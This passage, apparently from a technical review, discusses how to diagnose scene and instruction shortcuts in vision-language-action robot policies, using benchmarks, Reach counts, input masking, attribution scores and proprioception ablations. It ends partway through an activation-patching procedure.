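A policy that goes to a newly requested object may only have matched a name to an appearance. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the instruction doesn't name the correct target. A simulated two-armed robot receives a multiple-choice question, a list that assigns each answer to a visible block, and a request to place the correct block in a grey zone. In one example, the question is 27 minus 17 and the possible answers are 4, 10, 11 and 14.

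The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems, and general knowledge, each with four or ten choices. The block positions and the letter assigned to each answer change between episodes, so no location or letter is reliably correct. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations of these tasks and tested them on new questions, with 500 rollouts for each model on each suite.

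They report two success rates. The grasp success rate (GSR) is the share of rollouts in which the robot grasps any answer block, and the task success rate (TSR) is the share in which it gets the correct one. They combine the two into a normalised score for the choice of block,

nSG = ( TSR/GSR − 1/N ) / ( 1 − 1/N )

where N is the number of choices. Random choice gives 0 and perfect choice gives 1. For π0.5 on four-choice arithmetic, GSR was 98.0% and TSR was 32.8%. It therefore chose correctly in 33.5% of its grasps, and nSG is (0.335 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.11.

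| Model | Average GSR | Average TSR | Average nSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7% | 21.8% | 0.05 |
| π0 | 98.4% | 12.7% | −0.06 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1% | 12.6% | −0.06 |
| QwenGR00T | 95.1% | 10.7% | −0.07 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3% | 11.1% | −0.07 |

A policy that always grasped a random block would average a TSR of 17.5% across the four-choice and ten-choice suites. Only π0.5 beats that. Relative to chance, it did best on four-choice arithmetic and ten-choice general knowledge. In the latter, it picked the correct block 19.6% of the time, and nSG was again 0.11. The other four models in the table almost always grasp a block but choose no better than chance. Results were similar for π0.5 and GR00T when everyday objects such as toy cars and shoes replaced the blocks.

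Scores below chance need a separate explanation, since a policy that ignores the question should still choose the correct answer one time in N. Part of the shortfall seems to come from trials where the robot grasps the correct block but fails to place it properly. On arithmetic, such errors made up about 4% of QwenGR00T's failures after a grasp. Counting them as correct choices would close roughly half of the gap between its score and chance.

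A low score also doesn't show whether the policy failed to answer the question, match the answer to a block, or find that block. Yu and colleagues argue that the questions are easy enough for modern language models, and cite Qwen3-4B, which scores over 85% on the dataset that the word problems come from. But PaliGemma, the older model that π0 uses as its backbone, may be unable to solve them. Asking for a named block in the same scenes would help to separate a failure to reason from a failure to find the block.

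Yu and colleagues tried two ways to raise the scores. The first was to keep training the backbone on questions about images while the whole model learned the robot task, so that the backbone would retain its language ability. With this training, QwenGR00T's task success fell on all six suites, from an average of 10.7% to 8.2%.

The second approach was to have the model write out its reasoning before moving. ReasoningVLA, built from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, was trained on short solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash, each ending with the block to grasp. The model passed information to its action expert through eight special tokens placed after the written solution. Average task success rose to 16.0%, still below the 17.5% expected from random grasping.

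When ReasoningVLA grasped a block but failed an arithmetic task, its written solutions show that the main problem was the action expert not acting on an answer the backbone had already produced. The text contained a wrong answer in only 6.7% of these failures. In about 90%, the model wrote the correct answer and then picked up a different block. The eight tokens may be a poor way to pass on the answer, so another design might do better.

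## Telling a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut

Suppose a policy has learned to put butter in a basket. Someone replaces the butter with a carton of milk and gives the usual instruction, and the gripper closes on the milk. The policy has probably gone to a remembered location, which it could have recalled from either the name "butter" (an instruction shortcut) or the familiar scene (a scene shortcut). Both shortcuts lead to the same location because this scene's task is to fetch the butter. In the earlier notation, M(S) and M(scene) are equal, so repeating the test wouldn't distinguish the two shortcuts.

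### Crossing the two changes

Zhang and colleagues add a test that keeps the scene and changes the request. They use five tasks from LIBERO-Object, where every target stood at one of two places on the table during the demonstrations. Their two conditions are:

- **Position**, from LIBERO-PRO: the requested object swaps places with another object, and the instruction stays the same.
- **Task-paired**: the scene stays the same, and the policy receives the training instruction for another object in it.

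For example, a policy might learn to fetch soup from place A in one scene and then be asked for butter in the same scene. The butter was at place B in the butter demonstrations, but in this scene it is at place C. A policy that relies on the scene should go to A, one that relies on the name should go to B, and one that looks for the butter should go to C.

| What determines the target | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
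|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's training place | The place of the scene's original target |
| The instruction | The object's training place | The requested object's training place |
| Grounding | The object's current position | The requested object's current position |

The test only works if A, B and C are different places, so Zhang and colleagues kept only scenes where they are. In LIBERO-Object, this rules out some requests because the ten target objects share two training places, with five objects at each. If the newly requested object has the same training place as the scene's original target, both shortcuts lead to the same place.

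This overlap may affect how to interpret the results of LIBERO-CF, where π0.5 often touched the original object when asked for a different one. That looks like a scene shortcut, but an instruction shortcut would produce the same contact whenever the two objects had occupied the same place in training.

Using the exact training instructions also rules out unfamiliar wording as the reason a policy goes to the wrong object.

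The evaluator also has to check that the policy receives the new instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's released code for changed tasks reads the instruction from the file name. The policy therefore receives the original instruction while the simulator scores the new task, so even a policy that follows instructions perfectly appears to have a scene shortcut.

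Chen and colleagues corrected this and wrote a controller that extracts the target from the delivered instruction and uses the simulator's true positions. The controller succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts on the changed Object tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%, so π0.5's failure remains after the correction.

### Counting where the gripper first closes

Zhang and colleagues find the first step at which the gripper command changes from open to closed, and treat the nearest object at that step as the one the policy reached for. Reach is the share of rollouts in which this is the requested object. For tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a plate, they use the first contact instead.

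Reach measures which target the policy chose, while task success also depends on grasping, carrying and releasing the object. In one LIBERO-PRO task with swapped positions, π0.5 had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. The gripper first closed on the bowl in all 50 rollouts, but the policy never completed the task. When π0.5 reached the target, it succeeded in 75% of rollouts across the Object swaps but only 44% on Goal, so a low success rate on Goal is much weaker evidence of which target the policy chose.

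The measure can also miss a correct choice. In one scene, where the bowl stood 22.5 centimetres from its training position, π0.5 first closed the gripper on the bowl in only 2 of 10 rollouts but succeeded in 5. In at least three of those successes, it presumably closed the gripper too early or on something else and then recovered.

A high Reach indicates grounding only if the target has moved. SmolVLA never reached the target in the Object swaps but reached it in 88.8% of the Spatial swaps, probably because many Spatial swaps move the plate and leave the bowl where it was. The gripper can then reach the bowl by going to its usual place.

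A moved target can also land on a place that the policy already visits for another task. In two of the five Position tasks, those with the barbecue sauce and the butter, the swap puts the requested object on the other training place. A close there might come from grounding, or from a habit of going to that place. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a stricter count that doesn't credit these closes but keeps the rollouts in the total. For π0.5, this lowers the number of reaches from 42 to 28 out of 200. (A rerun of the same condition gave 43 and 29.)

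The choice of count also matters in the full Object suite. π0.5 reached the moved object in 110 of 500 rollouts, but in 50 of those the object was the cream cheese, which the swap had put on the other training place. On the five tasks without this problem, Reach was 14.0%, compared with 22.0% for the full suite. However, π0.5 never reached the milk, tomato sauce or barbecue sauce at that place, so putting an object there doesn't guarantee a reach.

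### What six models did

The comparison covers four models described earlier and two new ones. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, and TurboVLA is a small VLA built for real-time control. The table shows how many rollouts had the gripper first close at each place, using the looser count for the moved object. The remaining first closes were elsewhere.

| Model | Rollouts per condition | Object moved: on the object | Object moved: at its training place | New request: on the object | New request: at its training place | New request: at the scene's original target |
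|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 30 | 167 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 0 | 191 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 2 | 157 | 36 |

When the object was moved, the first five models behaved almost the same, closing the gripper at the object's training position in 796 of 800 rollouts. When the request changed, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the scene's original target every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 rollouts. π0 and π0-FAST nearly always went to the requested object's training position, even though another object was now there. A test that only moved objects would therefore have led an evaluator to diagnose the same fault in all five models.

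The results for OpenVLA-OFT agree with the earlier finding that it completes most Object tasks without an instruction. SmolVLA is more surprising, because it failed every Object rollout when Grant and colleagues removed the instruction. It may need familiar text in order to act at all, while the scene mostly determines where it goes. (The two studies may also have used different SmolVLA checkpoints.)

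Neither SmolVLA nor π0.5 fits neatly into one category. SmolVLA went to the requested object's training place in 30 rollouts, and π0.5 went to the scene's original target in 36. π0.5 was also the only model to reach moved objects, so its destination depends at least partly on the current image. Zhang and colleagues examine π0.5's attention and block some of its internal pathways to investigate this.

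### A name that stands for a place

Quanyi Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, had already described something close to the instruction shortcut, which he called "spatial overfitting". In five LIBERO-Object tasks the target is in the centre of the scene, and in the other five it is at the top right. Li replaced all ten instructions with two, telling the policy to pick up the cream cheese whenever the target was in the centre and the alphabet soup whenever it was at the top right.

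The policies still picked up each scene's original target and put it in the basket, with success rates of 94% for π0, 86% for π0-FAST, 99% for OpenVLA-OFT and 90% for UniVLA, a VLA whose developers train its vision-language and action modules separately. The cream cheese and the soup were still in the scenes, but the policies acted as if "cream cheese" meant "the object in the centre" and "soup" meant "the object at the top right".

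Li concludes that all four models link names to places. The experiment doesn't support this for OpenVLA-OFT, because the place linked to each instruction was also where the scene's own target stood. A policy that ignored the instruction would have scored just as well, and the crossed test suggests that OpenVLA-OFT did ignore it. Whether UniVLA links names to places remains open. Giving the soup instruction in a scene with a central target would have distinguished between the two explanations.

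In another test, Li moved the targets away from both places, and all four models scored 0%. The arm went to the old location, picked up whatever was there, and dropped it in the basket. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the result of the Position condition.

Li's evidence from the Goal suite is stronger, because its ten tasks share one scene and the scene can't indicate which object to fetch. Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. Li then steered π0 to put the juice on the stove by gradually blending the text representation of a wine-bottle task into that of a task ending at the stove. The arm went to the bottle's old place and took the juice. Across four such tasks, the policy succeeded 85% of the time. Destinations behaved similarly. The representation for placing something on the stove could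 make π0 drop an object into a basket that stood where the stove had been.

Li also built 20 tasks that join a pickup place from one training task to a drop-off place from another. π0 completed 9% of them with ordinary instructions. When Li switched halfway from the pickup task's instruction to the drop-off task's, success rose to 69%. With the same switch, π0-FAST completed 35%, UniVLA 2% and OpenVLA-OFT 0%. π0 evidently had the movements it needed and could produce them in sequence when given familiar instructions, but the ordinary instruction for the combined task usually failed to trigger them.

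### Choosing by habit, then tracking by sight

Chen and colleagues studied the same failures by labelling what the robot did instead of the requested task. They ran π0.5 on 381 altered LIBERO tasks, and an annotator compared each rollout with the demonstrated behaviours. In 69% of rollouts the policy did its original task, another familiar task or a mixture of these, and in 27% it did what the change required or came close. In the other 4% the robot did not move coherently. A second annotator labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them.

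The Goal results also show that the instruction affects what the policy does. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 performed a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 rollouts. The scene had not changed, so a policy that ignored the instruction should have kept doing the original task. Smaller edits often had no such effect. When they changed only the verb, π0.5 did the original task in 27 of 33 rollouts.

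On Spatial, π0.5 kept to the original placement in all 30 rollouts where the instruction named a new destination. The demonstrations in that suite always end at the plate, so the policy could learn them without attending to the word for the destination. The result doesn't show whether the scene or the rest of the instruction produced the original placement.

On Object, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and moved the target in two ways. After a swap, π0.5 kept its original choice in 25 of 30 rollouts and picked the right object in three. When they shifted the target 10 centimetres instead, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30.

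They then combined the two changes in nine rollouts, putting another object in the target's usual place and shifting that object by 10 centimetres. The policy followed the shifted object every time, so it was using the image to adjust its movement rather than replaying fixed coordinates. But it adjusted towards the wrong object, the one nearest to where the target used to be.

### How far the target moves

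If a policy corrects for small shifts, a test has to move the target far enough to reveal the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues moved LIBERO-Goal's bowl, cream cheese and wine bottle to six new positions each and left their training positions empty. The table gives Reach, based on 40 rollouts per model in each of the nearer ranges and 100 in the farthest.

| Model | Under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
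|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

For π0.5, π0-FAST and π0, Reach falls as the distance grows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback refines a movement near the object but often fails to redirect an arm already heading to a familiar place. The nine combined rollouts also fit this explanation. A version of π0.5 with different fine-tuning reached the target every time at 20 to 30 centimetres, so the failures at those positions didn't happen because the target was out of reach.

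Distance isn't the only factor in whether π0.5 reaches an object. When the wine bottle stood 41.5 centimetres from its training place, the model reached it in 7 of 10 rollouts at one position and in none at another. It reached the bowl in 2 of 10 rollouts at a position 22.5 centimetres away and in all 10 at one 23.7 centimetres away. The decline was steeper in a similar test with ten LIBERO-Object items, where π0.5 reached 179 of 200 targets moved less than 20 centimetres, 16 of 143 moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and none of the 246 moved farther. The percentages therefore don't describe a fixed range for the model.

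A mild test can hide a shortcut. Under LIBERO-Plus's layout changes, each of the six models reached the target in 88% to 95% of rollouts. OpenVLA-OFT reached it in 87.7% of these rollouts but in only 0.2% of LIBERO-PRO's Object swaps. Part of the difference arises because some of the layout changes add objects without moving the target, so the old location is still correct.

A very large move has the opposite drawback, since a policy may choose the right target but lack the skill to finish the task. For moves beyond 30 centimetres, π0.5 reached 24% of the targets but succeeded in 6% of rollouts.

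### Beyond a few simulated scenes

The crossed test used 100 or 200 rollouts per condition, but only five scenes. If the five scenes were a random sample and a policy took the scene shortcut in all of them, the 95% lower bound on the share of all such scenes in which it would take the shortcut would be 48%. The scenes weren't a random sample, because the test needs three distinct places.

When Zhang and colleagues ran LIBERO-PRO's swaps on all ten Object tasks, the five models other than π0.5 still closed the gripper at the training place in 466 to 496 of 500 rollouts. The choice of five scenes therefore probably doesn't explain the result, at least for moved objects. But LIBERO-Object is an extreme case, since its targets hardly move during training and each scene has its own task. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten tasks, OpenVLA-OFT does need its instruction. The crossed test therefore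 shows how a particular checkpoint behaves on one kind of task, and doesn't support calling a model "scene-driven" in general. SmolVLA, for example, mostly followed the scene here but never followed the camera viewpoint in the experiment by Gerigk and colleagues.

Results for individual objects can also differ between studies of the same model. In the full set of Object swaps, Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 94% of rollouts with the cream cheese and in none with the barbecue sauce. *RHO* reported success every time with the barbecue sauce. The two teams may have used different layouts.

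Evidence from outside LIBERO is similar but less specific. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), which covers three simulation benchmarks and real chemistry tasks, reports that pretrained VLAs often rely on visual scene shortcuts. These shortcuts lead them to the wrong target, while their local manipulation skills remain largely usable. *The Moving Eye* (2026) finds a similar problem with destinations. Its training data varied the position of a pen but kept the pen holder fixed for each camera view, and performance dropped significantly when the holder moved by one diameter.

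Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm. They trained it on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box, all in one layout. The policy succeeded in 40 of 40 trials in that layout and in 3 of 40 with the objects and the box at new positions. When a coffee can and a Coke can swapped places, it succeeded in 4 of 20.

All four tasks shared one layout, so the scene contained no information about which object to fetch, and the policy's perfect score must have depended on the instruction. An instruction shortcut is therefore a plausible cause of the later failures. But the published counts cover only task success, and some failures in the trials at new positions may have come from releasing the object where the box used to be. Recording which object the gripper closed on first would show how many failures began with the wrong target.

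## Masking parts of the input

An evaluator can find out which parts of the observation a policy uses by hiding one part at a time and keeping everything else fixed, including the starting noise. The hidden part may be a patch of the image, a whole camera view, or the robot's readings of its own joints and hand position. The evaluator then measures how much the planned movement changes, or how much the success rate falls over full rollouts.

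Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, used the planned movement to find which distractors in a toy kitchen affect a policy. For each image region r they computed

Δ(r) = average over k and t of ‖a(k, t) − ã(k, t)‖

where a(k, t) is the action at step t of the k-th chunk sampled from the original image, and ã(k, t) is the matching action when r is altered. They counted only the hand's change of position, and treated an object as influential if Δ was at least 2 millimetres. One of their policies, Octo, samples its actions at random, so an evaluator should also compute Δ with nothing altered to see how large it is by chance.

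### Why attention maps are not enough

Attention and gradient maps come from runs on unaltered images, but they sometimes agree with masking results. *FoveaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 places almost all of its image attention on the wrist camera, and masking experiments described below also show that π0.5 depends on that camera.

Saliency maps can be misleading. When Hancock and colleagues replaced their masking step with GradCAM, which combines attention weights with gradients, it missed some of the distractors that affected Octo. Removing the ones it found did not restore Octo's normal success rate.

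Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention from the action tokens to the image when training policies. In their viewpoint experiment, π0 still performed the task associated with the camera angle in 68% of crossed rollouts, and π0.5 in 79%. Small attention weights can have a large effect, and image information may also reach the actions through other tokens.

### The Interventional Significance Score

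Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, an ICML 2026 paper, define a score for each input token i, which can be an image patch or a piece of the instruction:

ISS(i) = E[ Σ over t of KL( π(· | X(t)) ‖ π(· | X(t) with token i replaced) ) ]

X(t) is the input at step t of a recorded episode, and the replacement is the average token of the same kind in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the action distribution changes.

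Replacing tokens one by one would take hundreds of runs per time step, so in practice they blur random parts of the image:

1. Run the policy on the original images and store its action a*.
2. Divide the images into a 7 by 7 grid. Keep each cell sharp with probability p and blur it otherwise.
3. Run the policy on the result and record the squared change in the action, δ = ‖â − a*‖².
4. Repeat with N random masks, and score each cell by

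S(i) = [ 1 / (N(1 − p)) ] Σ over k of (1 − m(i, k)) δ(k)

where m(i, k) is 1 if mask k leaves cell i sharp and 0 if it blurs it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use N = 100 and p = 0.3, so about 70% of the picture is blurred at any time. (They also call p a "masking ratio", which would suggest the opposite, but their formula only works if p is the chance of staying sharp.) This takes 5.18 seconds per time step, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary run.

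Using squared distance in place of the KL divergence assumes that the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ² in every direction. The divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The assumption is reasonable when there is one sensible movement. But if the robot could equally well take either of two cups, a trivial change to the image might switch it from one to the other and produce a large score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

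They also prove that S(i) is an unbiased estimate, but it estimates the average action change when cell i is blurred along with a random selection of other cells. The definition instead replaces one token and leaves the rest visible.

### An example with three regions

Suppose an image contains a cup that the robot should pick up, the robot's gripper, and a towel in the background. Blurring the cup shifts the planned movement by 3 centimetres, blurring the towel by 2, and blurring the gripper by 1. The shifts are at right angles, so their squares add up. Let p be 0.5.

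Four equally likely masks hide the cup. The squared change is 9 when the mask hides only the cup, 10 when it hides the cup and gripper, 13 when it hides the cup and towel, and 14 when it hides all three. The cup's score is the average of these values, 11.5.

| Region | Squared change when blurred alone | Score S | (S − 7) / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 9 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Towel | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Gripper | 1 | 7.5 | 1 |

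A region with no effect would score 7, the average change over all eight masks, so a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. Subtracting this average and dividing by p gives the difference between the average change when the region is blurred and the average change when it is sharp. The ranking of the regions stays the same.

Random masks have an advantage when the same information appears in more than one part of the input. If two cameras show the cup, hiding it in only one may have no effect, which could wrongly suggest that the policy doesn't use the cup. Some random masks will hide the cup in both views and reveal that the policy uses it.

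### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

The scores show that the policy uses the towel, but not whether it should. For that, Zhang, Xu and colleagues divide each image in advance into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and nuisance regions such as walls, reflections and distractors. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is

NMR@k = |H(k) ∩ nuisance| / |H(k)|

averaged over images, where H(k) is the set of highest-scoring pixels, making up k% of the image. (Their formal definition instead selects the tokens that account for the top k% of the total score.) If the three regions in the example are the same size and H contains the top two, the ratio is 0.5. If H contains only the top one, the ratio is 0, so the cutoff matters.

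If the instruction had been to put the cup on the towel, the towel would no longer be a nuisance and the ratio would be 0 with the same scores. An evaluator should therefore write down which regions matter before looking at the map. Some cases will still be debatable, since the cup's shadow may help a policy locate the cup, and a distractor matters if the arm has to go around it. A low ratio doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a policy might use the picture of a basket only to recognise a familiar scene.

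To test whether the ratio predicts generalisation, Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and ran it on those and 23 new ones. They ran each task 25 times under each of five random seeds. Across the 205 task-seed pairs, NMR@10 had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so the policy tended to do worse on tasks where nuisance regions had more influence.

Treating the 41 tasks as the independent observations gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlation. But the policy succeeded in 59% of rollouts on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones, and part of the correlation may reflect that gap. Small target objects could also contribute, by making a task harder and leaving more of the image to count as nuisance. The 10% cutoff was the best of the five tested. Because the study included only one policy, the result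 is better evidence of which tasks that policy will find difficult than of which of two policies will generalise better.

They also compared the score with attention maps by disturbing nuisance regions and checking whether changes in each map correlated with changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This comparison favours their score somewhat, because they calculate it from changes in the action. The attention weights also came from the image encoder, before the model combines the image information with the instruction.

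### A mask is also an unfamiliar image

The main weakness of masking is that a policy may react to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out other parts of the scan changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Someone relying on a masking test would wrongly conclude that the blacked-out parts contained evidence of the tumour.

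*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this "missingness bias" and finds that it can make the explanations from a common masking method indistinguishable from random ones. To measure it, researchers compare how often a classifier gives each answer on masked and unmasked images. For a robot, an evaluator could mask patches of empty table and check whether the arm starts to stall or drift in one direction.

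The outline of a mask can cause a different error. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tests cases in which the mask's shape reveals the hidden object. A grey patch in the shape of a mug would still show a robot where to reach, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't need to see the mug. A rectangle placed at random around the object hides its outline but still shows roughly where it is.

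Blurring an object produces a less unusual image than covering it with a grey patch, but it leaves the object's colour and approximate position. A small effect may therefore mean that the blur removed too little. Hancock and colleagues found blurring too weak for backgrounds and added random noise to them instead.

Inpainting uses an image-editing model to fill the region with plausible background. This removes the object more completely, but the edited picture can still differ from the images the policy was trained on. Hancock and colleagues restored Octo's normal success rate of 67% by inpainting only the distractors that influenced it. When they inpainted every irrelevant object, success stayed below normal. They suspect this happened because Octo's training images contained some clutter. With OpenVLA, both approaches improved success by 20 to 25%.

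Replacing an object with another from the training data keeps the image realistic, and a simulator can render the result without editing artefacts. But the effect depends on the replacement. Swapping a red cup for a blue one tests whether the policy uses colour, but gives little evidence about whether it needs a cup in that place. Using several replacements helps to separate these two questions.

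Another remedy is to train the policy on masked inputs so that the mask is familiar. *RageVLA* (2026) randomly drops inputs during training and uses the same masks in its tests. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it also teaches the policy to manage without each input, so the results may not apply to a policy trained without masking.

### Removing a camera

In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) masked each of Cosmos Policy's cameras in turn on LIBERO-Plus tasks that move the scene camera. The policy succeeded in 80.5% of rollouts with both cameras working, 66.6% with the scene camera blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out, based on 1,200 rollouts per condition. A public version of π0.5 succeeded in 100% of rollouts with the scene camera blacked out and 0% with the wrist camera blacked out.

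As with nonsense instructions, success without an input is easier to interpret than failure, so Huang and colleagues put more weight on the scene camera result. In a smaller test, filling that camera's image with black, grey or noise changed success by at most 5 points, so the choice of fill made little difference.

Changes to the wrist view less drastic than blacking it out also lower success, which suggests that policies do depend on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, tested 49 Diffusion Policy models on seven LIBERO tasks. Blacking out the wrist camera lowered success by 56.2 percentage points. Showing the target 10 centimetres from its true position in the wrist view alone lowered it by 33.3 points. The wrist image was otherwise normal, although the contradiction between the two cameras was also unfamiliar.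 *WARP-VLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 averages only 39.2% when the wrist camera's viewpoint shifts.

Masking a camera can show that an existing policy relies on it, even if the task doesn't require that camera. Retraining without the camera shows whether the policy can learn to do without it. After Huang and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy further with only the scene camera, it succeeded in 93.2% of standard rollouts.

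The effect of training with a wrist camera varies. *TAVIS* (2026) reports that retraining π0 without wrist cameras lowered its success from 47.1% to 27.5% with a moving head camera, and from 38.8% to 22.5% with a fixed camera. In *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), adding a wrist camera raised average success only from 82.5% to 83.4%. It helped with inserting an object by hand but lowered success on a pick-and-place task from 86.7% to 71.7%.

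### Removing the robot's own readings

A policy can also use the robot's joint and hand position readings as a shortcut. If the table is at the same height in every demonstration, the policy can learn to close the gripper at a particular hand height regardless of where the object is.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested this by fine-tuning π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. They then ran 30 trials per condition, with the table at that height or at a new one.

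| Version of π0 | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Retrained without readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Retrained without readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the readings, and success returned completely, so the readings had caused the failures and the policy could already do the task at the new heights. Across their real-robot tasks, removing the readings also raised average success with horizontally shifted objects from 6% to 64%. They stress that removing the readings works only if the policy outputs movements relative to the hand's current pose and the cameras show everything the task requires.

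On standard LIBERO, where object positions hardly change, π0 depends less on the readings. *ReViP* (2026) reports that masking the readings lowered its average success rate from 94.2% to 90.5%. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports that the effect of the readings depends on where they enter the model. Its policy did best when the backbone received them, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied models that feed them only to the part that generates actions.

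When changing an input has no effect, an evaluator should check that the policy receives that input before interpreting the result. Cui and colleagues found that NORA and MolmoAct scored exactly the same with corrupted readings because the models' code never passes the readings to the network. X-VLA uses the readings, and it lost about 20 points under the harshest noise. LingBot-VA doesn't use them, but one of its scores changed by 2.2 points, so Cui and colleagues treated differences of that size as uninterpretable.

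### Cues that have no region

Some cues, such as camera angle, can't be masked because they affect every pixel. An evaluator can instead swap the cue while keeping the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues did this by training on two tasks, each paired with its own cue, and then testing each task with the other's cue.

They also tried to stop policies from learning such cues, with a training method called task scrubbing. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the image tokens. Its gradient is reversed before it reaches the visual part of the policy, which therefore learns to make the classifier fail. The total loss is

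L = L(action) + w L(task)

where L(task) is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the method. The image remains complete, but its representation of the task keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction a more dependable guide. The table shows the results for the largest difference in viewpoint, before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairs |
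|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |

Scrubbing failed in one of π0.5's three runs, where the shortcut rate stayed near 90%. In RoboTwin, where the background colour predicted which side to place a block on, scrubbing raised π0's success on crossed pairs from 0% to 62%. On a real robot, with cup colour and a background towel as cues, it raised SmolVLA's success on crossed pairs from 47.5% to 92.5%.

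These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model and setting partly by its success on crossed pairs. Tuning w this way requires knowing the cue in advance. The experiments also involve only two tasks at a time.

New probes could still identify the task from the image tokens after scrubbing. The cue therefore remained available to the policies, but most no longer acted on it.

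### One planned movement or a full rollout

Measuring the change in one planned movement takes little compute and avoids the problem that an early difference in a full rollout changes what the robot sees afterwards. But it can miss errors that build up over a rollout. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a small policy without joint and hand readings that, one step at a time, matched recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy. When it controlled the robot, it succeeded in 18.2% of LIBERO-Object rollouts and 2.0% of LIBERO-Long rollouts.

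To locate the problem, the experimenters restarted failed rollouts from simulator states saved shortly before the grasp. The full policy completed 94.4% of these attempts, while the policy without readings completed 5.6%. The situations were therefore still recoverable, and the missing readings mattered most around the grasp. The experimenters could easily have missed this if they had tested only the opening movement.

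Some one-step measures do predict behaviour well. Gerigk and colleagues compare the action expert's internal state h on a crossed pair with its average state for two training pairs, one with the same instruction (c_task) and one with the same visual cue (c_cue):

m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

When this "action margin" is positive, the state is closer to the one associated with the cue. The margin calculated from the first image alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate in full rollouts, across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference.

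Another, less reliable measure compares how far the internal state moves when they change the instruction and when they change the cue. With the attention penalty, the instruction accounted for over 90% of the combined movement in every model, yet π0 and π0.5 still took the shortcut in most crossed rollouts. One-step measures are therefore useful for choosing which inputs to investigate, but measuring how much those inputs affect success requires full rollouts.

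## Tracing how object choice becomes a target location

Masking can show that a policy's movement depends on the picture of the apple and on the word "apple", but not how the network turns these into a location on the table. A policy that grounds its instruction has to combine the picture and the word somewhere between input and movement. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* traces that step in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot by copying internal activations between runs. This is the most direct method so far for distinguishing representations of which object the user wants from those of where the arm should go.

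### Patching a robot policy step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in a controlled way. For example, both can show the same table with an apple and a banana, with a request for the apple in one and for the banana in the other.

1. Choose a recipient input and a donor input, with the robot in the same pose in both.
2. Draw the action expert's starting noise once and use it in every run below.
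3. Run the policy on the donor input and save its activations at the chosen layer and tokens.
4. Run the policy on the recipient input, unaltered, and save the planned movement.
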